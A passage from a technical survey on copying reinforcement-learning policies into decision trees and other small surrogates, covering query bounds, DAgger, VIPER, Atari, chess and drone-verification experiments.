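| 200 | 9.5% | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.006% |

Between 1,000 and 5,000 random queries, the error fell by a factor of 4.8, close to the factor of five expected from the counting bound. Choosing the cases didn't help at first, probably because a copy trained on only five answers can't locate the boundary well. By 1,000 queries, the error with chosen cases was a quarter of the error with random ones.

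The income classifier was easier to copy than most. Gaikwad fitted a power law to the errors from random queries on seven tasks and got exponents from 0.32 to 1.12. At an exponent of 1.12, halving the error takes about 1.9 times as many queries. At 0.32, the exponent for telling pictures of T-shirts from pullovers, it takes almost nine times as many. All seven boundaries were flat, so the kind of boundary can't explain the difference. The distribution of cases and the training method must matter a lot too.

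In the same paper's theory, copying from classes alone takes a number of queries proportional to d/ε in the worst case, and answers that reveal how close the boundary is reduce this to d log(1/ε). For well-behaved distributions and flat boundaries, chosen queries achieve the faster rate with classes alone. The paper reports that counterfactuals reduced the queries needed for 2% error on the income task by a factor of more than 25, but the errors in its table imply a factor of about six.

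The last column also overstates how many queries a clever copier would need. The line from a query to the nearest point across a flat boundary meets the boundary at a right angle. A single counterfactual therefore gives both the boundary's direction and a point on it, which together determine it. The experiment needed hundreds of queries because it used the answers for ordinary training instead of calculating the boundary directly.

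### Queries and computing time

The counting bound assumes that the copier can find a small tree that fits the answers, which may be hard even with more queries. *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023) describes a simple method that always finds such a tree, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of features, so it may be practical for 20 features but is impractical for 200. An older method by Ehrenfeucht and Haussler takes time on the order of d^(log s), but its tree may also have about that many leaves, rather than s.

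Koch and colleagues prove that finding the smallest decision tree is NP-hard, even if the copier can choose the queries and accept a small constant share of errors. The difficulty is purely computational, since it remains even if the copier already has a correct but larger tree.

These hardness results apply only when the copy must be a small tree and the distribution of states is unfavorable. If all states are equally common, chosen queries make it possible to find a small tree in only slightly more than polynomial time. The problem is also easier if the copy doesn't have to be a tree. In 1993 Kushilevitz and Mansour showed how to copy trees over yes/no features quickly with chosen queries, again assuming equally common states. Any such policy can be written as a weighted sum of parity rules, and for a small tree a few large weights account for nearly all of the sum. Their method queries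 pairs of states that share some of their features to estimate how much weight a group of parity rules carries. It discards the light groups and splits the heavy ones until it has found the important rules. The resulting copy is accurate, but a weighted sum may be much harder to read than a tree.

Some policies are practically impossible to copy with any surrogate class. Servedio reviews proofs that, under cryptographic assumptions, certain functions are unpredictable for any efficient learner. For example, a policy could encrypt the state with a secret 128-bit key and act if the first digit of the result is 1. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, so by the counting argument, about 1,830 random queries would be enough for a copier with unlimited computing power to reach 95% fidelity. But if the cipher is secure, no feasible computation would do better than guessing, even though the policy has a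 short description. Such a policy would probably not be useful for driving a car.

### Errors that build up over an episode

Ross and colleagues' bound of T²ε mistakes over T steps comes from adding up the mistakes that could follow from each possible first mistake. At each step, the copy makes its first mistake with probability at most ε. In the worst case it never recovers, so a first mistake at step one leads to T mistakes in total, a first mistake at step two leads to T − 1, and so on. The sum is at most ε × T(T + 1)/2, which grows with the square of T.

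Suppose a copied driving policy has a 0.1% chance per step of leaving the lane and cannot return once it does. On average, it spends 4.9 of the first 100 steps outside the lane, and 368 of the first 1,000. If it always returned after one step, the averages would be 0.1 and 1.

The number of queries a copy needs depends greatly on whether it can recover from mistakes. A copy that can't recover needs an error rate of about 0.001% to average fewer than five bad steps in 1,000. For the eight-leaf tree with 20 features, the counting bound gives 4.9 million queries at that rate. A copy that recovers at once can meet the same target with an error rate of 0.5%, which takes about 9,800 queries.

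Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger for this problem. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it, the copier first trains a copy on episodes of the target. The copier then runs the copy in the environment and queries the target for its action in each state the copy reached. The copier adds these answers to the earlier data, trains a new copy on all of it, and repeats the process. In early rounds, the target may take over some steps at random so that a bad copy doesn't spend all its time in useless states. After a few rounds, the data include states at the edge of the road and the actions the target would take to get back.

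DAgger only helps if the copy can recover from its mistakes. Its guarantee is the earlier bound of uTε, where u is the loss caused by a single mistake. If one mistake can ruin the whole episode, u is proportional to T, and the guarantee is no better than that of plain imitation. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that the better bounds assume the surrogate class can achieve a low error in the states the copy visits, and that they give no guarantee for a particular amount of data. DAgger also needs a target that can be queried in arbitrary states. A variant called ThriftyDAgger reduces the number of queries by making them only when the state is unfamiliar or the task seems likely to fail.

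### When the length of an episode matters

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that plain imitation is often better than the T² bound suggests. The idea is to count episodes instead of steps, which is easiest to see with trees. Suppose the copier watches m complete episodes of the target and finds a tree with s leaves that matches every action in them. Call a tree bad if it would disagree with the target at least once in more than a fraction ε of episodes. A bad tree matches every action in m episodes with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, so the earlier calculation applies without change. For eight leaves, 20 features and four actions, about 980 episodes are enough for the copy to match the target throughout at least 95% of episodes, however long they are.

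Until the first disagreement, the copy and the target take the same actions and therefore reach the same states. So when the copy runs alone, at least 95% of its episodes match the target's, and it loses at most 5% of the largest possible return. If longer episodes offer more reward, the loss can still grow with T, but in proportion to T instead of T². Longer episodes also contain more actions to record, so 980 episodes of 1,000 steps amount to 980,000 labelled states.

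Foster and colleagues prove a similar result for any finite class of policies that contains the target, using log loss, a common training objective. They also prove that no method can improve on this result in general, even one that can query the target as DAgger does. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beam Rider, the share of reward that the copies lost didn't grow with episode length.

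The argument requires that the target doesn't act at random, the policy follows the same rule at every step, and the surrogate class contains the target. If each step has its own rule, the number of possible policies grows exponentially with T and the advantage disappears. If the target acts at random, the number of episodes needed for a given loss can again grow with T².

A surrogate that is too small fails the last requirement. Every copy in its class disagrees with the target in some states, and a long episode will probably reach one of them. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studied copies that see only part of the information available to the target, which has the same effect. Errors grew strongly with episode length under plain imitation and less under DAgger. Foster and colleagues had found little growth in similar tasks when the copies could match the target. Together, these results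 suggest that an unsuitable surrogate class causes more of the problem than a shortage of data. If so, a complex boundary does extra damage in long tasks, because a small copy keeps making mistakes however many queries the copier makes.

Episode length also matters when the target is noisy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a target that sometimes acts at random and a copier that tries to match the policy underneath. If 10% of actions are random, only about one 100-step episode in 38,000 contains no random action. If one wrong action permanently takes the episode off course, only those rare episodes show how the underlying policy behaves near the end. Plain imitation then needs about 46,000 times as many episodes as it would without the noise. If the copier can query the target in the copy's own states, the number of episodes needed grows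 only as a power of the episode length T, because the copy can reach the late states without the noise and query the target there.

When actions are continuous, a copied steering angle may be very close to the target's, but it is never exactly the same. The copy and the target therefore disagree from the first step, and counting matching episodes is useless. Fidelity depends instead on whether small deviations shrink or grow. If each step enlarges a deviation by 10%, an error of one millimeter becomes almost 14 meters after 100 steps.

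*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that this can happen even in a stable environment, where disturbances die away by themselves. The proof uses two environments, each with its own target policy. Each policy keeps its own environment stable but would destabilize the other, and the recorded episodes don't contain enough information to tell which environment is the real one. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would be a poor imitation. If a copy does imitate the target, and its actions vary smoothly with the state, its error can therefore grow exponentially with the length of the episode. In an unstable environment, no method that learns only from watching the target can rule this out.

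The exponential growth is a worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain imitation works well if the recorded states are sufficiently spread out around the target's usual path, because the copier then sees how the target corrects small deviations. In their simulations, copies that committed to four or eight actions at a time did better than copies that chose each action separately. Foster and colleagues experimented with a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions, and found that copies of its policy didn't get worse with longer episodes.

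## Comparisons across tasks: state size and the quality of small copies

The counting bound implies that extra features make a policy only slightly harder to copy, while extra leaves make it much harder. It doesn't identify which kinds of task produce policies that need many leaves, but several groups have provided some evidence by copying trained policies on tasks ranging from balancing a pole to playing chess. Most of them wanted policies that people can read or check, so they used small decision trees as surrogates and measured return more often than fidelity.

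### VIPER

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a variant of DAgger that produces smaller trees. It works as follows:

1. Run the target for some episodes and record each visited state with the action the target chose.
2. Give each recorded state a weight, equal to the future reward the target expects there minus the future reward it would expect after the worst possible action.
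3. Draw a new training set from the records, choosing states in proportion to their weights, and train a decision tree on it.
4. Run the tree, query the target in every state the tree reaches, and add the answers to the records.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds and keep the tree that does best in testing.

Suppose the target policy's expected future reward from some state is 100. If the worst action would reduce this to 98, the state's weight is 2. If the worst action would reduce it to 10, the weight is 90, and the state appears 45 times as often in the new training set. A small tree can't choose the right action in every state, so the weights make it use its leaves for states where mistakes lose a lot of reward.

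Without weights, training can select the wrong copy. Bastani and colleagues prove this with a corridor that has a large reward near its left end and a slightly smaller one at its right end. To collect the large reward, the target walks left, then turns down a side passage just before the end. Suppose each end is 99 steps away and the surrogate class contains only "always go left" and "always go right". Going left agrees with the target in 99 of 100 decisions but misses the passage and earns nothing, while going right agrees in only one and earns almost the full reward.

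Someone who sees only the target's chosen actions can't calculate the weights. VIPER calculates them from the target's estimates of future reward, or from the logarithms of its action probabilities if it has no such estimates.

For the Atari game Pong, the target network plays from images, but the tree received seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle. After 80 rounds of ten episodes each, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (385 of them leaves) that averaged a perfect score of 21 over 50 games. DAgger without the weights needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. Both methods needed less than half as many nodes to score 20, with 127 for VIPER and 3,459 for DAgger.

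VIPER's trees for four tasks were of very different sizes:

| Task | Features | Tree nodes | Tree's return | Target's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, moving right | 4 | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 5 | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 7 | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a running robot) | 17 | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

Tree size rises with the number of features across these four tasks, but four is a very small sample, and the tasks differ in other ways. For example, the Pong policies choose among three actions, while the half-cheetah policy sets six continuous motor forces at every time step, so its tree has to approximate smooth curves with flat segments.

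A copy with a perfect return can still behave differently from its target. In simplified Pong, a program that checks trees found that the 31-node tree could lose if the ball started near the edge of the screen, where the paddle swung back and forth and might miss. The original network didn't make this mistake, but the 50 test games had not exposed the difference.

### Forty thousand small copies

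Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They distilled trained networks from a public collection into linear formulas, ordinary trees, trees with slanted cuts and very small neural networks. This produced about 40,000 copies across 16 environments: eight classic control tasks such as cart-pole, four robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, and four Atari games. In the Atari games, the copies received data about the objects on the screen instead of pixels.

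To compare surrogate classes, Kohler and colleagues rewrote the copies as plain Python programs that do one operation at a time. They measured how long each program took to choose an action and how many bytes it occupied. They trained a model to predict these two quantities from seven attributes of the environment, and calculated how much each attribute contributed to the predictions. The number of features was the strongest predictor of both, accounting for 80.9% of the total importance for time and 35.5% for size. The number of actions contributed 1.4% for time and 2.0% for size.

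Return followed a similar pattern. Small copies almost always matched their targets on the classic control tasks, but on average they fell short on the robot tasks and the Atari games. Some fairly simple copies solved Pong, which has 20 features in this version, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180.

These results are weaker evidence about state size than they would seem from the total of 40,000 copies. About 35,000 of the copies were for classic control and only about 400 were for Atari. State size is also a property of the environment, so the sample size is 16 environments. Thirteen have at most 24 features, and the other three are Atari games with 180, 188 and 452. The number of features therefore mostly separates these three games from the other environments, and anything else peculiar to them would predict the results about as well.

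Part of the relationship also follows from how linear policies are built. For each action, a linear policy has one weight per feature and a constant, so it contains 126 numbers for Pong and 3,258 for Seaquest, however simple the target's boundary is. The Seaquest program takes longer to run because it is longer. An ordinary tree can leave out irrelevant features, but a linear formula fitted in the usual way includes them all.

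Besides having different features, Seaquest has 18 actions to Pong's six, and the researchers set a separate score for "solving" each game. They gave the Atari copies 100,000 labelled states in each game, which may be enough for one and too few for the other. The failure on Seaquest could come from the state size, the number of actions, the difficulty of the game, the size of the copies or the shortage of data, and we can't tell which from this comparison. Since Kohler and colleagues measured return rather than fidelity, it is unclear whether the Seaquest copies often chose the wrong action or made a few mistakes that greatly reduced their return.

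### How large the trees grow

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied ten policies into trees with at most 1,024 leaves and then pruned them. In one task, MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the state has only two features, the car's position and speed. The trees for this task stopped growing at 340 leaves even when the limit was 2,048. Tree-growing programs normally stop when every leaf contains training states with only one action, so 340 leaves were probably enough to match the target policy in every training state.

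Cart-pole trees kept growing far beyond the size the task requires. One tree, pruned to six leaves, balanced the pole as well as before. The staircase effect is a likely explanation for the extra growth. A good balancing rule adds up the positions and speeds of the cart and the pole, so its boundary is slanted, but a tree can balance the pole without following that boundary exactly. High return can therefore require far fewer leaves than high fidelity, and a study that measures only return can't show how many leaves a faithful copy would need.

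The trees did worst on two robots with 17 features each. The half-cheetah copy scored 5,023 and its target 8,898, while the copy for Walker2D, a two-legged robot, scored 1,815 and its target 3,917. Ringer and Tokic suspect that 1,024 leaves were too few. On Swimmer, a robot with eight features, the copy and target both scored 355. This again fits the idea that more features make copying harder, but Swimmer also has only two motors to control, while the other robots have six each.

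How good a copy looks depends heavily on its target. VIPER's half-cheetah tree kept 96% of its target's return. Ringer and Tokic's kept only 56%, but it scored about 1,000 points more with roughly a fifth as many leaves. It looks worse because it was copying a much stronger policy, though the two studies may also have used different versions of the simulator. On LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to land softly, a copy scored 233 and its target only 149. Ringer and Tokic think the target may have been overfitted, meaning it had learned details of its training that didn't help it elsewhere.

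Their pruning method removes the least visited parts of a tree and checks the return after each cut, because some rarely visited parts are crucial. In a version of LunarLander with continuous controls, return fell from 236 with 1,024 leaves to 138 with 116 leaves, but a tree with 32 leaves earned 206. Scores varied so much between episodes that some of this pattern may be noise. Still, return clearly need not change smoothly with tree size, so a graph of the two may not show how complex a policy is.

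### When fidelity and return diverge

In the Atari study by Qian and Zhao, as noted earlier, one faithful copy played badly and a less faithful one outscored its target. Their training method makes such results less surprising. For each visited state, they calculated how much each of 16 features contributed to the target's decision. They grouped the states by these contributions, with one group per action, and picked one state on the border between each pair of groups. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions and Road Runner has 18, so the copies learned from only 36 and 153 labelled states, respectively. The low fidelity of some copies may reflect this small sample more than the complexity of the target.

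Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, trained similar surrogates on all the states that the target visited. The targets were trained with three common methods, DQN, PPO and A2C. Trees now matched the returns of the DQN and PPO policies for Ms. Pac-Man almost exactly. In Road Runner, they earned 98.9% and 102.7% of their targets' returns. Logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum for each action and picks the action with the highest sum, earned between 74% and 107% of the targets' returns in the same four cases.

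These policies play from images, but the trees that copy them take only 16 numbers as input. A neural network computes those numbers from each stack of four frames, or 28,224 pixel values. That network may do most of the difficult processing, so the good results may not show that trees can copy policies with rich states. Qian and colleagues also scored full, unpruned trees, which may be large.

The A2C policies for Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner were trivial to copy because each took the same action in all of its recorded states (173,506 for Ms. Pac-Man and 278,159 for Road Runner). A decision tree with a single leaf copies either policy perfectly in those states, although the games offer 9 or 18 actions and the policies receive thousands of pixel values.

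Copies did worse on LunarLander, although it has only eight features and four actions. Trees kept 81.8% of the PPO policy's return, 55.0% of the A2C policy's and 45.6% of the DQN policy's. Ringer and Tokic's copy earned 156% of its target's return. With that copy included, the results for LunarLander vary more than the trees' results across the two Atari games. Researchers who use a single target per task can easily mistake a peculiarity of the target for a property of the task.

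Ranking the DQN copies by fidelity would have put them in the wrong order. The tree agreed with the target in 78.0% of states and logistic regression in 73.0%, but logistic regression earned 198.4% of the target's return, more than four times as much as the tree. A return so far above the target's suggests that the target was weak, and a less faithful copy of a weak policy can do better by not copying some of its mistakes. Qian and colleagues chose return as their main measure for this reason.

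### Measurements of the target itself

Return and surrogate size are only indirect evidence about a policy's boundary. Cohan and colleagues counted the networks' linear regions directly and found the modest rise during training described earlier. Paths produced by random actions crossed regions at about the same density as the trained policy's own paths. The researchers had expected the regions to become much denser where the policy spends its time, since this would allow finer control. LunarLander, which doesn't involve the repetitive motion of a walking robot, showed a similar gradual rise during training.

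Cohan and colleagues also trained networks to imitate half-cheetah policies. Paths of the same length crossed far fewer regions in these networks than in networks trained by reinforcement learning. If the imitations were faithful, many of the original regions were unnecessary for reproducing the behaviour. As Cohan and colleagues suggest, the difference could also come from how the networks were set up before training.

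Their half-cheetah networks had between 32 and 192 units and earned about 3,900 on average, close to the 4,189 that VIPER's target earned. For this robot, a network with a single layer of 32 units has 774 weights, while VIPER's tree has 9,757 nodes. The comparison is indirect because the networks weren't copies of VIPER's target, but it suggests that the robot's 17 features and six motors are more of a problem for trees than for small models in general.

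A policy's resistance to noise may be a better guide to how well it can be copied. In *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, Green and Sheppard trained two networks with nearly equal scores for each of three tasks. They added random noise to each network's estimates of future reward and recorded how much noise it took to make play worse. A policy withstands more noise if its preferred action usually has a much higher estimated reward than the alternatives, or if the close decisions don't matter much. The test therefore relates to how far the visited states are from the decision boundary, although it measures that distance in expected reward.

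Green and Sheppard then copied each network with trees that predict its estimates of future reward. In cart-pole, both networks earned the maximum of 500. Copies of the less robust network earned 15 to 19, no better than random actions, while copies of the more robust one earned 54 to 75. In MountainCar, copies of the less robust network usually failed to reach the top of the hill, while copies of the more robust one came close to the score of the network they copied. Results were mixed in the third task, swinging a jointed chain upwards, with a clear improvement in two of four comparisons.

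Each task had only one pair of networks, so some other difference within a pair could explain the results. Even the best cart-pole copies were poor, although a tree with a single question was enough for VIPER's version of the task. Predicting estimates of future reward may be the harder problem, as Feng and Zhong's theoretical results would suggest. Prediction error was also a poor indicator of how well a copy played. In MountainCar, the copies that failed had errors about a third as large as those of the copies that succeeded, though the two targets' estimates may have been on different scales.

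### Chess

A chess position fits into a string of 77 characters, shorter than the list of 180 numbers for Seaquest. But there are far too many positions to memorize, and the best move may depend on what happens many moves later. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to copy Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches through possible continuations before it moves. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in about 530 million positions from human games, with 50 milliseconds for each move. They trained neural networks to predict these estimates without search and to play the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

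The largest network, with 270 million weights, reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against humans, which is grandmaster level. In a tournament among programs, it was rated 2,299 and its target 2,711. By the usual formula for chess ratings, this 412-point gap means the network would score about 9% against its target. In the online games, Stockfish helped a little by choosing among the network's top five moves in clearly won positions, because the network otherwise sometimes switched between different ways of winning and never finished the game.

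In a set of smaller experiments, a network with 9 million weights chose Stockfish's move in 63.0% of test positions. Guessing would achieve about 3%, since each position has roughly 30 legal moves. Some of the disagreements are harmless because Stockfish's estimates often tie. For example, every move that leads to a forced checkmate counts as a 100% chance of winning. The researchers picked arbitrarily among the tied best moves, so even a perfect player could not be expected to match every choice. On the other hand, 14.7% of the test positions, mostly from openings, were also in the largest training set.

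Networks that learned only Stockfish's chosen moves agreed with it in 56.7% of positions, compared with 63.0% for networks that learned its estimates for every legal move. The gap seems to be mostly due to the amount of data, since each position provides an estimate for every legal move but only one best move. With the total number of weights fixed, agreement was 51.5% with two layers and 60.7% with eight, but only slightly higher, at 61.2%, with 32. A four-layer network did worse than the two-layer one.

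Making the networks larger didn't close the gap to Stockfish. In the tournament, going from 9 million to 136 million weights added 234 rating points, but going from 136 million to 270 million added only 40. *CHSM8* (2026), which presents a chess network that follows instructions about playing style, reports a new test of the same three networks, in which the 136-million-weight network was rated 2,584 and the largest 2,505.

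Agreement and playing strength rose together in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025), which compared several ways of learning from Stockfish. The best of them first predicts how the game will continue and then chooses a move:

| What the copy does | Agreement with Stockfish | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates the value of positions | 21.5% | 1,028 |
| Predicts the move directly | 22.1% | 1,075 |
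| Predicts and searches with 100 simulations | 27.3% | 1,186 |
| Estimates the value of each move | 31.5% | 1,294 |
| Predicts the continuation first | about 41% | about 1,728 |

Fidelity evidently predicts return better in chess than in LunarLander. One reason may be that Stockfish is so strong that a copy rarely gains by choosing a different move.

The advantage of predicting the continuation fits the theoretical result that a surrogate can replace stored complexity with planning. Stockfish is hard to copy largely because it searches, and a network without search has to store the results of that search in its weights. According to *CHSM8*, searching raises the rating of a network called ChessLFM by about 310 points but increases its time per move from 24 to 759 milliseconds.

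## Experiments that change the features or the form of the copy

Chess and LunarLander differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference makes a policy hard to copy. Keeping the target fixed and changing one thing about the copy is more informative. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) did this with simulated drones, varying the decision tree's input features and the number of tests it could apply to them.

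### Drones on a grid

In the main version of the task, five drones move around a 20-by-20 grid and try to reach three stationary targets within 200 steps. At each step, a drone stays put or moves one cell up, down, left or right. It detects targets only within two cells, but it can send one of 128 messages to every drone within eight cells. A neural network chooses the drone's action from what the drone observes, the messages it has received and a memory of earlier steps.

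Farooq and Iqbal wanted to check safety properties, such as a low risk of collision, with a program that needs a finite model and can't work on the networks directly. They therefore copied each drone's policy into an ordinary decision tree. They trained the trees on 100,000 recorded pairs of state and action and measured fidelity on another 20,000. With at most 15 questions on any path, the trees had about 1,800 leaves. Their fidelity depended strongly on the features:

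| Features the tree receives | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| 14 raw observations | 78.2% |
| Spatial features added | 89.4% |
| Communication features added | 94.7% |
| Task features added (50 in total) | 97.9% |

The number of features more than tripled, and the share of disagreements fell from 21.8% to 2.1%. In the comparisons across tasks, copies had tended to be worse when there were more features, but those tasks also had different policies. In this experiment the policy stayed the same, and the trees could leave out any feature that didn't help. They used only 32 to 38 of the 50. By the counting bound, a tree with a given number of leaves also needs only about 23% more queries with 50 features than with 14.

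### Alignment and missing information

An added feature can help a tree in two ways. The first is by restating information the tree already has in a form that lines up with the policy's boundary. Suppose a drone changes its behaviour when a target is within 3.5 cells, a region that covers 37 cells of the grid. A tree that receives the distance can separate these cells from the rest with one split. A tree that receives only the horizontal and vertical offsets can separate the same cells row by row, as in the staircase problem, but it needs 17 leaves.

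A feature may also give the tree information it didn't have, which extra leaves can't replace. The network's action depends on the messages a drone receives, but the 14 raw observations don't include them. If the network moves left after 70% of the messages that arrive in some situation and right after the other 30%, a tree without the messages can match it at most 70% of the time in that situation. *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) describes how drones form such messages. The sender's network turns its observation and memory into a list of numbers, finds the closest entry in a learned codebook, and sends only that entry's index. A message can therefore carry information from the sender's memory that the receiver has never observed.

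The feature experiment mixes these two effects. The 5.3 points gained from communication features probably come mostly from new information. The spatial features gave the largest gain, 11.2 points, and some of them, such as the distance to the edge of the grid, only restate the drone's position. But they also include the distance to the nearest target, which the raw observations don't show beyond two cells. The task features include the time remaining and which targets the team has already captured. Farooq and Iqbal credit the whole gain of 19.7 points to features that align with the network's boundaries, but their design can't establish that. Training much deeper trees on the raw observations would help separate the two effects, because any disagreement that remained with plenty of leaves and data would have to come from missing information.

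The experiments varied the depth of the trees only with all 50 features. Fidelity was 91.2% with at most 10 questions, 95.4% with 12, 97.9% with 15 and 98.3% with 20. Going from 15 to 20 questions raised the number of leaves from about 1,800 to 4,200 but removed only a fifth of the remaining disagreements. That is about what the staircase argument predicts for a slanted boundary involving five features. The small gain could also mean that the trees lack information, since the networks have a memory and the trees have only a few features that summarise recent steps. In any case, the 0.4-point improvement is smaller than the variation between training runs, which was about 1.2 points.

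### Larger teams

With three, five and seven drones, fidelity was 98.2%, 97.9% and 96.8%, while the number of states in the model of the whole team rose from 142,000 to 9.87 million. Each tree copies one drone and chooses from the same 50 features whatever the size of the team, so its inputs grow much less than the team's state space. The small drop in fidelity therefore doesn't show that a 70-fold larger state space hardly matters for copying.

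The fidelity figures also understate the effect of team size, because the trees for three drones had at most 12 questions per path and the others had 15. With a limit of 12, going from three drones to five raised disagreements from 1.8% to 4.6%, and with a limit of 15, going from five to seven raised them from 2.1% to 3.2%. One possible reason is that the features cover messages from at most four neighbours, while a drone in a team of seven can have six.

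### Where the copies disagree

For teams of five, 68% of the disagreements occurred in crowded areas, where a drone had at least three others within message range. Only 7% occurred when another drone was within two cells and a collision was a real danger. Farooq and Iqbal don't report how common crowded states are overall, so the 68% may partly reflect how much time the drones spend in them. Still, the figure fits the idea that the boundary is most complicated where many messages arrive at once.

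The location of the errors matters because the fidelity figure alone guarantees nothing about safety. If a copy and its target disagree in a share ε of states, the chance that their behaviour diverges at all within H steps is at most H × ε. The target's risk of a collision is therefore at most the copy's risk plus H × ε. For these trees, that comes to

0.3% + 200 × 2.1% = 420.3%.

Farooq and Iqbal point out that the bound is vacuous, because a probability can't exceed 100%. To guarantee a risk below their limit of 1%, the trees could disagree in at most 0.0035% of states. Even that figure doesn't account for five drones making separate decisions at every step.

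Farooq and Iqbal instead ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes. The networks collided in 0.2% of episodes, close to the 0.3% calculated from the trees. They reached all three targets in time in 48.2% of episodes, a larger gap from the trees' 43.8%. (Elsewhere in the paper, Farooq and Iqbal report a success rate of 73.8% for the networks and don't explain the difference.) A tree with 97.9% fidelity disagrees with its network about four times on average in a full-length episode, so most disagreements must be fairly harmless.

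A team of copies may perform poorly even when each copy closely matches its own drone. In *MAVIPER*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) copied teams of policies into trees with at most six questions per path, and measured performance instead of fidelity. In one task, two defenders have to cover two targets so that an opponent can't tell which is real. When the researchers trained the two trees separately, both relied mostly on the position of the real target. When they grew the trees together, each tended to concentrate on a different target. With four questions per path and a range of opponents, the trees grown together succeeded in about 77% of episodes, compared with 33% for those trained separately. Both kinds of copy had the same depth limit, so the difference came from the training method.

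### Discrete and continuous messages

Farooq and Iqbal also copied drones that send lists of 64 continuous numbers instead of one of 128 codes. They used two existing designs, CommNet and TarMAC. In CommNet, a drone averages the messages it receives, while in TarMAC it learns how much weight to give each one. The trees reached 97.9% fidelity for the drones with codes, but only 86.3% for TarMAC and 84.7% for CommNet.

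Farooq and Iqbal had to sort the continuous messages into 128 groups for the program that checks safety. Trees that received the original numbers reached 85.1%, and using anywhere from 64 to 512 groups kept the figure for TarMAC between 84.8% and 87.1%, so this rounding doesn't seem to explain the gap. A more likely cause is that the network can react to a weighted sum of all 64 numbers, which produces slanted boundaries that ordinary trees copy badly. If so, part of the difficulty comes from using trees as surrogates, and a small network might copy the same drones well, but the experiment included no other kinds of surrogate.

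The main weakness of this comparison is that the policies for the three designs were trained separately. Their success rates were similar, between 70% and 74%, but equally good policies can differ greatly in how easy they are to copy, as Green and Sheppard found with cart-pole. The drones with codes may have happened to learn a policy with a simpler boundary. Fidelity also did not rise steadily as the codebook shrank, as it should have if coarser messages made copying easier. It was 97.6% with 256 codes, 97.9% with 128 and 95.8% with 64. These policies were also trained separately, so the small differences may be accidental.

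A copy can rely on discrete features even if its target doesn't. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, copied a neural network that changes how the parts of a simulated power grid are connected in order to prevent overloads. They shuffled the values of each feature to see how much each model depended on it. The network depended mostly on how heavily the lines were loaded, a continuous quantity. A decision tree copy with 100 leaves depended mostly on which parts were connected to which, but it still chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states.

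The connections evidently worked as a substitute for the loads in the recorded states, all of which had at least one line above 85% of its capacity. Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that the substitute could fail if the same connections occurred with different loads. The task was also easier than one might expect with 219 possible actions, because one leaf, with a single action, covered 89.6% of the samples.

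A much larger copy, a forest of 100 trees with 190,628 nodes, did worse, agreeing with the network in only 63.3% of states. Dmitruka and Freivalds had recorded three randomly sampled actions for each state instead of the network's preferred one, so the same state often appeared with different actions. They suspect the small tree picked out the most common action more reliably. On a simulated three-week run, both copies lasted to the end in 59 of 100 episodes, compared with 37 for the network.

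### Slanted cuts and linear leaves

Actions can be continuous too, as when a policy sets the force of a motor, but this doesn't always make copying harder. Ringer and Tokic copied policies for two versions of MountainCar into ordinary trees, one with a choice of three actions and one with a continuous force. Both copies came within about 1% of the original policies' returns.

In general, though, a tree with a fixed action in each leaf can only approximate a smooth policy in steps. If the correct force rises linearly from 0 to 1 as some feature increases, a tree with 10 equal leaves is off by up to 0.05, and one with 100 leaves by up to 0.005. A single leaf containing a linear formula can match the force exactly.

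Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) combined such formulas with slanted cuts in *ORCAID*, a method that also merges neighbouring regions when one formula fits both. They copied policies for nine control tasks and compared the results with ordinary trees and with Cubist, an older method that has linear formulas but cuts along one feature at a time. Because the actions are continuous, they measured the mean squared difference between the copy's action and the target's instead of the share of matching actions. For six of the tasks, this table gives the copy's return as a percentage of the target's, then the error in thousandths, then the size of the copy:

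| Task | Ordinary tree | Cubist | ORCAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 99%; 20; 185 | 97%; 22; 49 | 98%; 17; 24 |
| Pendulum | 93%; 37; 1,625 | 95%; 21; 250 | 92%; 24; 59 |
| Inverted pendulum | 85%; 7; 848 | 82%; 8; 27 | 84%; 15; 19 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 5%; 42; 4,147 | 69%; 12; 1,595 | 103%; 12; 146 |
| Swimmer | 95%; 58; 2,384 | 101%; 36; 2,761 | 90%; 59; 62 |
| Half-cheetah | 47%; 72; 6,032 | 85%; 42; 7,500 | 78%; 51; 3,215 |

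ORCAID's copies were smaller than the ordinary trees on all nine tasks and had a lower average error on seven. Cubist's error was lower than ORCAID's on seven tasks, but its copies were always larger. This suggests that the linear formulas do most to improve fidelity, while the slanted cuts mainly make the copies smaller.

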